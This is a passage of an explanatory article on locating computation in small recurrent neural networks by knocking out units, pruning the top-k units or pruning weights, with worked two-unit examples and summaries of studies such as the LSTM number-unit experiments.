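# Locating computation in small recurrent networks by neuron knockout, top-k pruning and weight pruning

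## Small recurrent networks and the three ways of removing parts

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a sensor, one item at a time. After each item it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which is all it carries forward from earlier items. Each number in the list is a hidden unit, or neuron. The network's weights determine how these numbers change, and training adjusts the weights until the network's answers are mostly right. Since nobody writes the rules by hand, usually nobody knows how the trained network does its task.

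One way to locate a computation in a small recurrent network is to remove parts of the network. A researcher can switch off a single unit, keep a handful of units and switch off the rest, or cut some of the connections between units, and then repeat the same test. The drop in performance measures how much the missing part mattered, at least for that test and that way of removing it.

Neuroscientists have reasoned this way for two centuries. The French physician Pierre Flourens cut out parts of animals' brains and watched what the animals could no longer do. As *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts, animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance. Flourens's instruments were too crude for small, precise lesions, and he concluded that cognitive functions spread diffusely over the whole cerebrum. Broca and Wernicke later studied patients with brain damage.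 In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner studied the patient H.M., who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. In all such cases, as *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* explains, researchers infer a function from a dysfunction. Lesion studies can identify the regions a function needs, whereas brain scans find regions that are merely involved, an advantage that Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) stress in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*.

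Geneticists do the same with genes. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* (Yeung, Sahin and Andrews, 2022) reviews a project in which a group of laboratories deleted the genes of budding yeast one at a time. About 1,000 genes proved essential, and the yeast survived the loss of any one of the other 5,000 or so. Later screens covered all of the roughly 18 million gene pairs and found about 550,000 for which losing both genes hurt growth more than expected from the two single losses. A harmless single knockout is therefore weak evidence that a gene or a part of a network does nothing.

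Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that technical limits make it hard to silence a single neuron in a living brain. In an artificial network, a researcher can delete any unit exactly and record what every other unit then does.

### The update and the readout

A plain recurrent network consists of two formulas:

```
h_t = f( W_hh h_(t-1) + W_hi x_t + b )      (update, at every step t)
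y   = W_oh h_T                              (readout, after the last step T)
```

Here x_t is the input at step t, and h_t is the hidden state after that step, a vector of n hidden units that starts at h_0 = 0. The matrix W_hi holds the input weights, through which x_t reaches the units. The n × n matrix W_hh holds the recurrent weights, through which the units at one step influence the units at the next. The bias b adds a constant to each unit, and the activation function f acts on each unit separately. The output weights W_oh turn the final hidden state into y, which has one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. Some networks give an answer at every step rather than only at the end. The networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), use these formulas without the bias.

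Two choices of f are common. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is f(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The choice matters for knockouts because a ReLU unit is often already at zero, and setting it to zero then changes nothing, while a tanh unit only passes through zero between negative and positive values.

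Writing out three steps shows what sets a recurrent network apart:

```
h_1 = f( W_hi x_1 + b )
h_2 = f( W_hh h_1 + W_hi x_2 + b )
h_3 = f( W_hh h_2 + W_hi x_3 + b )
```

Unit 2 is the second number in each of h_1, h_2 and h_3, and it has the same weights at every step. By the third step, the first input has passed through W_hh twice. Silencing unit 2 for the whole run therefore removes three numbers and also alters the hidden states from which the other units compute their values at steps 2 and 3. The unit may have stored something at step 1 and compared something at step 3, but the overall drop in performance doesn't show how much each loss contributed.

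Many recurrent networks add gates to this update. Gates are small extra layers whose outputs, between 0 and 1, set how much of the old state is kept and how much new material is added. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has three gates and a separate memory cell beside h_t. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two gates and, as *Understanding LSTM* (2019) notes, no separate cell. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) shows that an LSTM whose gates discard the old cell and let everything else through is a plain tanh network with one additional tanh.

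### Three operations on one matrix

A network with four hidden units has a 4 by 4 matrix of recurrent weights. By the usual convention, w_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i, so row i contains the weights into unit i and column i contains the weights out of it. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (Senthil and Chaudhuri, 2026) also uses this convention.

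```
             from 1   from 2   from 3   from 4
to unit 1     w11      w12      w13      w14
to unit 2     w21      w22      w23      w24
to unit 3     w31      w32      w33      w34
to unit 4     w41      w42      w43      w44
```

The three operations leave different remains (a dot marks a weight that no longer has any effect):

```
knock out unit 3       keep units 1 and 3      prune six weights

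w11  w12   .   w14     w11   .   w13   .       w11   .   w13  w14
w21  w22   .   w24      .    .    .    .        .   w22  w23   .
 .    .    .    .      w31   .   w33   .       w31  w32   .   w34
w41  w42   .   w44      .    .    .    .        .   w42   .   w44
```

A knockout, or ablation, replaces a unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the input, without retraining the network. The simplest such value is zero. With unit 3 at zero, the weights in column 3 contribute nothing. The weights in row 3 still feed into the unit, but the knockout overwrites the result, so they have no effect either. The knockout therefore disables seven of the sixteen recurrent weights, along with the unit's input weight, bias and output weights. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines a lesion as setting to zero all weights into or out of the chosen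 units.

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses the full knockout for some experiments and a partial one for another, which zeroes only a neuron's recurrent outputs and leaves its connections to the output layer intact. In the picture above, the partial knockout deletes column 3 but keeps the rest of row 3. The neuron still contributes directly to the readout, and the experiment measures its influence on the other neurons and on its own later values.

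Top-k pruning ranks the units by some measure of importance, keeps the k highest, and knocks out all the others together. Only a k by k block of W_hh remains, so pruning removes a larger share of the recurrent weights than of the units. Keeping half the units leaves a quarter of the recurrent weights, and keeping 4 units out of 16 leaves 16 weights out of 256.

Weight pruning sets individual entries of W_hh to zero and leaves every unit in place. Senthil and Chaudhuri compare several rules for choosing the entries, including magnitude pruning, which keeps the weights with the largest absolute values, and random selection as a control. They do not retrain the network after pruning. Even a unit that loses its whole row and column still receives x_t and feeds the readout, unlike a knocked-out unit.

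Deleting one connection can do more harm than deleting the whole neuron it belongs to. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) evolved a 19-neuron network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, then lesioned each neuron and each connection. The most damaging cut to a single connection was the one from neuron 0 to itself. Silencing neuron 0, which removed all 11 of its connections including that one, had little effect. Neuron 0 represented the choice "no action", and its connection to itself inhibited it. When only that connection was cut, neuron 0 overrode the other choices and the player froze. Silencing the whole neuron prevented this because it could no longer influence the choice.

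### Necessity, sufficiency and concentration

A set of units is necessary for a performance if silencing the set destroys that performance, under a stated intervention. A set is sufficient if the performance survives when all the other units are silent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, turn both into scores:

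```
necessity of S   = 1 - (performance with S silenced) / (intact performance)
sufficiency of S = (performance with all but S silenced) / (intact performance)
```

They advise comparing each score with the scores of random sets of the same size, which is sensible because removing any four of sixteen units may do some harm.

A two-unit network is enough to separate the two ideas. ARC gives weights, set by hand, for a ReLU network that reads two numbers and reports the position of the smaller one (in ARC's terms, the second largest of two) without ever making a mistake:

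```
W_hi = [ +1 ]     W_hh = [ -1  +1 ]     W_oh = [ +1  -1 ]
       [ -1 ]            [ +1  -1 ]            [ -1  +1 ]
```

After the first number, unit 1 holds x_1 if x_1 is positive, and unit 2 holds −x_1 if x_1 is negative. Together they store the number and its sign. At the second step, unit 1 becomes max(0, x_2 − x_1) and unit 2 becomes max(0, x_1 − x_2). If the second number is larger, only unit 1 is active and the readout favours the first position. If the first is larger, only unit 2 is active and the readout favours the second.

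If unit 2 is held at zero throughout, the network still answers correctly when given 1 and then 2, because unit 1 goes from 1 to 2 − 1 = 1. Given 2 and then 1, unit 1 goes from 2 to max(0, 1 − 2) = 0, so both scores are zero and the network gives no answer. Unit 1 ends above zero only when x_2 is larger than both x_1 and zero, which happens three times in eight for numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The scores tie the other five times in eight, and breaking each tie with a coin toss gives an accuracy of about 69%.

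In a network with only two units, silencing unit 2 is the same experiment as keeping only unit 1. It shows that unit 2 is necessary for full performance and that unit 1 alone is not sufficient. Silencing unit 1 instead gives the same result with the units swapped, so full performance requires both units.

The numbers in this example also depend heavily on the scoring method. Unit 2's necessity score is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which looks low only because guessing already gives 50% accuracy; the knockout removes 62.5% of the performance above chance. The handling of ties can distort the scores even more. A program that settles every tie in favour of the first position would report 50% accuracy without unit 2 and 87.5% without unit 1, although the two units have mirror-image roles.

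Concentration is the degree to which a small fraction of the units accounts for a network's performance. It can differ greatly between networks that do the same task about equally well. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) shows this in non-recurrent networks with a single hidden layer of 200 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. All of them scored above 90%. The experiment ranked the units by Shapley value, a unit's average contribution over all orders in which the units could be added, and removed the top 40. Accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with regularisation, here a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without it. Concentration therefore depends partly on how a network was trained, so a figure for one network does not generalise to the task.

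### Why small networks are a good place to test this

A small network has few enough units to test them all. The library *candle-mi 0.1.9* includes code for ARC's networks that zeroes each unit at every time step, records the change in accuracy, and then does the same for every pair. A network with 16 units requires 16 single knockouts and 120 pair knockouts. An ordinary computer can also test every possible subset of the units, and the results show whether a shortcut, such as ranking units by single knockouts, gives the right answer.

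The three networks that ARC analyses in detail show how far this goes:

| Hidden units | Weights in total | Subsets of units | Recurrent weights | Subsets of recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 16 | 432 | 65,536 | 256 | about 10^77 |

Testing units exhaustively is easy in all three. Testing recurrent weights exhaustively is already infeasible at 16 units, so pruning them requires a rule for choosing which to remove. How long each test takes also matters. Fakhar and Hilgetag's 19 neurons have only 524,288 subsets, but each test meant playing the game, so they sampled 1,000 random orderings instead of trying every combination.

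Networks of this size are also used to study behavior. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained GRU networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. Networks with one to four units often predicted those choices better than the standard cognitive models. Two units worked best for monkeys in a task where the better option switched without warning. The human tasks required 5 to 20 units, which is still few enough to silence individually and in every pair.

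## Knocking out one hidden unit

The simplest removal experiment silences one hidden unit for the whole run, measures how much worse the network performs, restores the unit and moves on to the next. As an algorithm:

```
choose a test set, a score, and a replacement value r_i for each unit i
run the intact network on the test set; record its score s_0
for each unit i from 1 to n:
    for each test sequence:
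        for each step t from 1 to T:
            compute h_t from h_(t-1) and x_t
            overwrite entry i of h_t with r_i
        read the answer from h_T
    record the score s_i and the drop s_0 - s_i
    stop overwriting unit i
```

The knockout overwrites the unit's value after the update and before anything uses the new state, so the value the unit computed never reaches the readout or the other units. The weights don't change, so restoring the unit only requires not overwriting it on the next pass.

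Scanning a network with n units takes n + 1 passes over the test set. Each step of a plain network takes about n² multiplications for the recurrent weights, so the number of multiplications in the full scan grows roughly as n³. For ARC's 16-unit network, which reads ten numbers, one sequence takes about 2,900 multiplications and the full scan about 49,000 per sequence. A laptop can run the scan on 10,000 sequences in seconds.

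Sampling noise is a bigger problem. An accuracy of 95% measured on 1,000 sequences has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a drop of half a point could be noise. Testing every unit on the same sequences helps, because an unusually hard batch then lowers all the scores.

To run the algorithm, the researcher must choose the replacement value, where in the unit to write it, and the score. Each choice can change which units look important.

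### The replacement value

Zero ablation sets the unit to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. In a recurrent network that average usually differs from step to step, so the researcher must also decide whether to use one average or one per step. Resample ablation sets the unit to the value it took on another randomly drawn input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a fourth option, which is to set the unit to the constant that leaves the network performing as well as possible.

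Their argument distinguishes two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes the unit's information about the current input. Spoofing introduces false information. The new value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the remaining units so badly that later activations stop making sense. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete everything the unit carried about the current input, since none of the inserted values depends on that input. If one method does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing.

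The best constant minimizes spoofing. Any method that inserts a value chosen independently of the input has an expected loss equal to the average of the losses its values would cause as constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the components of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation, so by this measure most of the damage from zeroing a component was spoofing.

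*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a trained network. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's activation into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Removing the average matters because the other units were trained with it present. If unit 3's activation stays near 2 and feeds unit 5 through a weight of 0.4, it adds about 0.8 to unit 5, much like a bias, and zeroing unit 3 removes that contribution on every input.

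Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the replacement values on a single scale. They take pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail, and define the dose of a replacement value v as

```
dose = 2 (m - v) / D
```

where m is the midpoint of the unit's activations on the two statements and D is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the unit as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the unit its partner's value. Suppose a unit reads 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Writing 2 gives a dose of 0 on both. Writing 0 gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on the false one, which exaggerates it. So a researcher who zeroes this unit hasn't silenced it at all; every statement now gets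 a strong signal for "false". Mean ablation also lands at a different dose for each pair, though usually a milder one.

### The two-unit network worked by hand

ARC's hand-built network, which reports the position of the smaller of two numbers, is small enough to show exactly how far the replacement value can move a result. In the intact network, unit 1 ends at max(0, x_2 − x_1) and unit 2 at max(0, x_1 − x_2). With unit 2 at zero for both steps, unit 1 holds max(0, x_1) after the first step and max(0, x_2 − max(0, x_1)) after the second. For independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the inputs fall into four groups:

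| Inputs | Share | Right answer | Unit 1 at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 < 0 < x_2 | 2/8 | first | x_2 | correct |
| 0 < x_1 < x_2 | 1/8 | first | x_2 − x_1 | correct |
| x_1 < x_2 < 0 | 1/8 | first | 0 | tie |
| x_2 < x_1 | 4/8 | second | 0 | tie |

Accuracy is therefore 50% if ties go to the first position, 68.75% if a coin decides and 87.5% if they go to the second.

The two tied groups have different causes. In the third row, the network has lost the first number, because only unit 2 stores it when it is negative. In the fourth row, unit 2 should have been the active unit at the end. Zeroing unit 2 only at the last step leaves the stored number intact, so unit 1 ends at its proper value and the outputs tie exactly when x_1 is larger. Accuracy is then 50%, 75% or 100% under the same three tie rules. Zeroing unit 2 only at the first step produces no ties but gives a wrong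 answer in the third row, so accuracy is 87.5%.

Mean ablation at the last step replaces the unit's value with the average of max(0, x_1 − x_2). Because x_1 − x_2 has variance 2, this average is 1/√π, or about 0.564. The network now outputs the first position only if x_2 exceeds x_1 by more than 0.564. It is wrong when x_2 exceeds x_1 by less than that, which happens on 15.5% of inputs, so accuracy is 84.5%, with no ties.

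The same reasoning covers the other replacements:

| Value written into unit 2 | Ties to first | Ties to chance | Ties to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, both steps | 50% | 68.75% | 87.5% |
| Zero, last step | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Value from another input, last step | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Mean, both steps (0.399, then 0.564) | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Mean, last step (0.564) | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
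| The constant 0.001, last step | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The result in the last row follows from what the two units encode at the last step. Unit 1 is above zero exactly when the second number is larger, so when it is inactive, that already implies the other answer. A tiny constant in unit 2 is then enough to make the network choose the second position. Unit 2 therefore adds no information about the answer at this step beyond what unit 1 carries, and nearly all the measured damage comes from the inserted value.

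With unit 2 held constant at both steps, even the best pair of constants, a value just above zero at the second step and one about 0.15 larger at the first, reaches only about 88%. The network loses the other 12 points because it no longer retains negative first numbers. Using the best constant measures how well the network could do without the unit's information, but it also tunes the network slightly. The 99.97% figure is therefore little guide to what unit 2 contributes to the network as built.

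### States the intact network never reaches

In the intact two-unit network, exactly one unit is above zero after each step. Zeroing unit 2 at the last step puts both units at zero on half of all inputs, and replacing its value with its mean puts both above zero on half of all inputs. Resampling uses only values that unit 2 takes in the intact network, but it still produces one of these two combinations half the time, because the two units' values then come from different inputs.

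Mixing unit values from different natural states usually produces some states that are not natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for networks in general in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using a disc as their simplest example. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r. The points at its right edge and top edge are both natural, but taking the horizontal coordinate from the first and the vertical coordinate from the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. All such mixtures are natural only if the natural states fill a box aligned with the units' axes. Trained units almost always vary together, so natural states rarely fill such a box.

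An unnatural state doesn't always give misleading results. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless when the next weight matrix maps it to zero. In the two-unit network, adding the same amount to both units changes neither the next hidden state nor the readout, because every row of W_hh and W_oh contains one +1 and one −1. The impossible state (1, 0.564) therefore has the same effect as the natural state (0.436, 0). Mean ablation gives this network the wrong value for the gap, but the resulting state still acts like a natural one. A divergence is pernicious when the unnatural state activates pathways that play no part in normal operation. The network may then fail for reasons unrelated to the unit's job, or give the expected answer by a route it never normally uses.

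Recurrence makes the problem worse because the altered state is the starting point for the next update. If d_t is the gap between the altered and the intact hidden state, then for small gaps

```
d_(t+1) ≈ F W_hh d_t
```

where F is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the activation function. After each update the knockout overwrites the unit again and adds a fresh error. Suppose one unit keeps a running total of another unit's output, and the replacement value is 0.1 too high. After ten steps the total is off by 1. If the recurrent weights also enlarge the total by a tenth at every step, it is off by 1.6. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so long sequences can carry a network well beyond anything in training. The gap can also shrink when the recurrent weights damp it, which is why a replacement value that is safe over three steps needs checking again over thirty.

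Recording the other units during a knockout and comparing their activity with its normal range shows whether the knockout disrupted the whole network. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* gives an example in a 512-unit ReLU network that moves an agent along a track and earns a reward for stopping in the right zone. Hawes and Nolan held the sixth principal component, a weighted combination of all the units, at zero. It accounted for only 4.1% of the variance in activity, yet performance on trials without a cue fell by 93%. Activity stayed within its usual region and single neurons kept their usual firing rates, so a breakdown of the whole network can't explain the failure. When they instead multiplied every recurrent weight by 1.1, reward fell to 12.8% and activity went far outside its usual region.

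*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) silences units by changing the input instead of writing values into the network. Its method changes the input gradually, always by the smallest movement that lowers the chosen units' activity at the required rate, until those units reach zero. This avoids unnatural states, because every other unit has a value that the network computes for some input. However, a changed answer may reflect the new input as much as the silenced units.

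### How much the choice has mattered in practice

Most recent comparisons of replacement values use transformers, the non-recurrent networks behind today's language models. They show when the choice of replacement value changes a conclusion, but they can't show how errors build up over the steps of a recurrent network.

Zero ablation and mean ablation set a unit to nearly the same value when its average activation is close to zero. This may hold in a plain tanh network if its units vary evenly around zero. ReLU units can't be negative, so any ReLU unit that is ever active has an average above zero, and the two methods will differ.

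Large effects tend to persist when the ablation method changes. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zeroed the 1% of units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. Accuracy fell by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. Mean ablation of the chosen units also did more harm than mean ablation of random ones. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the neurons most important to one domain hurts tasks in that domain far more than other tasks. This holds for zero ablation, mean ablation and counterfactual ablation, which takes values from a matched input. Under zero ablation, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on one domain's own tasks and by 0.7 points on the other tasks.

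Small effects are less reliable because they can depend on the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines parts of language models that seemed to specialise in particular kinds of input. Under resample ablation, the specialisation was statistically significant in every model. Under mean ablation it was not significant, and under zero ablation it disappeared and even reversed in two models. Most likely, the resampled values themselves had produced the effect.

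No replacement value is best in every case. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses zero ablation because mean ablation gave consistently more variable results. The choice can matter more when more parts are replaced. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), choosing between zero, mean and resampling changed the result by at most seven points when the experiment removed a few components, but by about thirty when it kept those components and replaced everything else. For a small recurrent network, running the scan under two or three replacement values takes seconds. A unit that ranks high under all of them is a much better candidate than one that ranks high only under zero.

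### Hidden state or cell state

An LSTM unit has two numbers that a researcher could overwrite. For a single unit, the update is

```
C_t = f_t C_(t-1) + i_t c_t
h_t = o_t tanh(C_t)
```

where C is the memory cell, c_t is the proposed new content, and f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. The rest of the network sees only h.

Zeroing C_t and zeroing h_t have the same effect on the rest of the network if done at every step. Zeroing C_t makes tanh(C_t) zero and therefore h_t zero. Zeroing h_t leaves a value in the cell, but that value can affect the rest of the network only through h_t. The two knockouts differ if the unit is zeroed for only some steps, because zeroing h_t preserves the unit's memory for later use, while zeroing C_t erases it.

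Overwriting the cell and overwriting h also differ for any replacement other than zero. If the cell is held at its mean, h_t is the output gate times a constant, and the gate still responds to the input. The unit therefore still passes on information, so it hasn't been knocked out. Writing the mean into h avoids this problem. A GRU has no separate cell, so overwriting its hidden state also erases the unit's memory.

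### What to score

Accuracy changes only when an answer changes between right and wrong. Removing a unit that supplies half the margin between the right answer and the runner-up may therefore leave accuracy unchanged, but the loss used in training reflects the smaller margin. Loss also avoids the problem of ties. Zeroing unit 2 at the last step raises the two-unit network's average cross-entropy loss from 0.21 to 0.45, whatever the tie rule. But loss also rises when a network becomes less confident in answers that are still right, so a unit that looks important by loss may not affect any answers. Li and Janson compare the damaged model's predictions with the intact model's instead of with the correct answers, which also counts cases where one wrong answer replaces another.

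A task-specific measure is sometimes more informative than either. Hawes and Nolan scored each of their 512 units by how far silencing it moved the place where the agent was most likely to stop. They fed the network a fixed series of inputs, because an agent that behaves differently would otherwise receive different inputs, and the score would mix the effect of silencing the unit with the effect of the changed inputs. Units with similar activity along the track differed widely in this score, so a unit's activity is a poor guide to its influence.

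An average over the whole test set can hide a unit that matters for only some inputs. Without unit 2, and with ties broken by coin flip, the two-unit network scores 68.75% overall. Splitting the test set by correct answer gives 87.5% when the smaller number comes first and 50%, which is chance, when it comes second. This split suggests what unit 2 does, which the average doesn't show. The average also hid a unit's role in the best-known single-unit study of a recurrent network.

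### Two units for singular and plural

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a network that had learned to predict the next word of English Wikipedia text. It had two layers of 650 LSTM units, for a total of 1,300, which is large compared with the networks above but tiny compared with present-day language models. They tested grammatical agreement. After "the boys near the car", the verb should be the plural "greet", although the nearest noun, "car", is singular. The network passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

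They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and scored every sentence type separately, with 600 sentences for each condition. Two units stood out:

| Sentence type | Intact | Unit 988 silent | Unit 776 silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | under 10 points lost | under 10 points lost |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | under 10 points lost | under 10 points lost |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | under 10 points lost |
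| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | under 10 points lost | 48.0% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | under 10 points lost | 78.3% |
| mixed sentences from real text | 93.9% | under 10 points lost | 75.3% |

Unit 988 matters only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. No other knockout consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the difficult sentences, where a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb.

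On the mixed test set (last row), knocking out the plural unit has a clear effect, while the singular unit has none that reached the threshold, although it is just as decisive in its own condition. If knocking out a unit lowers the score by 33 points on a tenth of the sentences and changes nothing on the rest, the average falls by 3.3 points, and a scan of 1,300 units could easily miss it.

Agreement between neighbouring words survived every single-unit knockout. Lakretz and colleagues traced this to other units that switch to the number of each new noun, which is enough when nothing stands between subject and verb. Because these units can handle such sentences, the two number units look unimportant there. They probably also explain why silencing unit 988 did little harm after "the boy near the car", where the latest noun has the same number as the subject.

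The finding has held up in other languages. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the experiment on an Italian network and extended it to grammatical gender. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (2025), Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina trained eight LSTMs of the same size on French from different random starting points. Each had between one and five units whose removal seriously disrupted gender agreement, by more than 40% in some constructions. The critical units had different index numbers in different networks, as expected, since nothing in training ties a function to a particular index.

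Silencing these French units hurt agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the default, built diffusely into the weights, and that only feminine needs an explicit signal. If so, a network whose gender unit is zeroed will default to masculine. The tie rule likewise supplies a default answer in the two-unit example. The answer a damaged network defaults to will look as if it needs no units, and this can be detected only by scoring each condition separately.

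### Units specialised by label

The second study from 2019, *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (Xin, Lin and Yu), trained a much smaller network, an LSTM with 50 hidden units, to mark the names in news text. The LSTM gives each word one of nine labels: the beginning or the continuation of a person, place, organisation or other name, or "not a name".

They measured how sensitive each unit was to each label before silencing any units. A unit's contribution to a label is its activation times its output weight for that label. Its sensitivity to the label is its average contribution on words that receive the label, minus its average contribution on all other words. Some units were sensitive to a single label. Unit 10, for example, had a sensitivity of 1.05 for the beginning of a miscellaneous name and below 0.2 for every other label. Unit 17 was sensitive to two labels, and unit 7 to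 hardly any.

To check the measure, they set units to zero one after another in order of their sensitivity to a chosen label, without restoring any. Accuracy on that label fell much faster than on the others, while overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because ordinary words make up most of any news text and keep the average high. Unit 38 was among the ten most sensitive units for both the beginning of a place name and the continuation of an organisation name, and accuracy on both labels fell when it was set to zero.

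The experiment is stronger evidence that groups of units specialise than that single units do, because each drop after the first comes from a network that is already damaged. The sensitivity measure also covers only a unit's direct effect on the readout, so a unit that works mainly by influencing other units at later steps would score near zero. Knocking out that unit alone would reveal its role, unless another unit can take over.

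Some recurrent networks contain no single unit that stands out. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) tests a state space model, a recurrent network with a linear memory update, on telling stimuli apart. The model had 50 hidden units, as many as the network of Xin and colleagues, and silencing any one of them did not significantly reduce performance. The two units with the largest effects were not part of the sequence of timed activity identified in the main analysis. Performance did decline as more units were silenced together, and the course of the decline depended on the order in which they were silenced.

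## Removing or keeping the top k units

Single knockouts can miss effects that appear only when several units are silent together. To measure these, a researcher ranks the units by importance and silences the top one, then the top two, then the top three. Top-k pruning instead keeps only the top k units.

### Two curves

Let v(S) be the performance when the units in a set S run normally and the researcher silences all the others, under a stated replacement value. If N is the full set of n units and T_k contains the k highest-ranked ones, then

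```
removal(k)   = v(N without T_k)
retention(k) = v(T_k)
```

The removal curve starts with the intact network and ends with every unit silenced, and the retention curve goes in the opposite direction. There is evidence that the top units are necessary if performance falls early in the removal curve, and that they are sufficient if it rises early in the retention curve.

To correct for guessing, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, rescale both curves so that the intact network scores 1 and a network with every unit silenced scores 0:

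```
score(S) = ( v(S) - v(no units) ) / ( v(N) - v(no units) )
```

Three imaginary networks with ten units each show how the rescaled curves can disagree:

| How the units combine | Removal curve | Retention curve | Sum of the two, k = 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds a tenth of the performance | falls by 0.1 per unit | rises by 0.1 per unit | 1 |
| The task needs all ten | 0 from k = 1 | 0 until k = 10 | 0 |
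| Any one is enough | 1 until k = 10 | 1 from k = 1 | 2 |

A sum below 1 suggests that the top units and the rest depend on each other, while a sum above 1 suggests that they can substitute for each other. Accuracy misses small drops in performance and can distort the sum, so a score that changes smoothly is safer.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a disagreement of the second kind. It ranks the connections between components in four transformers by their effect on whether the model continues a sentence with a living agent or a lifeless cause. Recovering 85% of the effect took 1.74% of the connections in one model and 7% to 13% in the other three. Yet removing the top 20 connections cut the effect to below a tenth in all four, while removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. A removal curve alone would have suggested a mechanism of about 20 connections,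 which is far too few to reproduce the effect on their own.

### A figure for concentration

The smallest k at which the rescaled score reaches 0.95 can summarise the retention curve. This threshold is a convention. For example, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, uses a target of about 80% and finds the required share of neurons by binary search, which halves the range of candidates at each test.

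Binary search assumes that the curve rises steadily, but it may not. In the image networks of *Certified Circuits* (2026), accuracy on the target class peaked at an intermediate number of neurons, then declined as more neurons added competing features. Such a curve can cross the 0.95 threshold more than once. Computing every point for a 16-unit network takes only 17 passes over the test set, so it is easy to find and report the smallest k from which the score stays above the threshold.

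The figure also needs a baseline from random sets of the same size. Suppose a network has 16 units and needs 4 specific ones. A random set of 8 contains all four only 3.8% of the time, so success with the top 8 is good evidence that the ranking is informative. If any one of the four would do, a random set of 8 succeeds 96% of the time, and the same result is almost no evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of equal size, and every circuit beats all 100. A ranking that can't beat random sets hasn't located the computation, though beating them is only a minimal test.

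The walking rhythm in a simulated fly nerve cord is an extreme case of computation concentrated in a few neurons. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) tested a published 148-neuron circuit that produces this rhythm in a recurrent model of 4,604 neurons. The experiment always keeps 145 of the 148, which are the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons. Of the model's other 4,459 neurons, only 3 are needed. The rhythm survived on all 32 random draws of the model's parameters when those three were kept, whichever 73 other neurons were added, while sets of 221 neurons that lacked them failed on every draw. A random choice of 76 from the 4,459 would include all three about five times in a million.

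Silencing any one of the three neurons in the reduced circuit also destroyed the rhythm on every draw. Each is therefore necessary in the reduced circuit, but this doesn't show that it is necessary in the full network. Mahdavi and colleagues found another neuron that can largely replace one of the three. Putting it in the missing neuron's place cut the average loss from 0.912 to 0.078, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full network contains this substitute, so removing the original there could do much less harm.

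### What keeping k units does to a recurrent network

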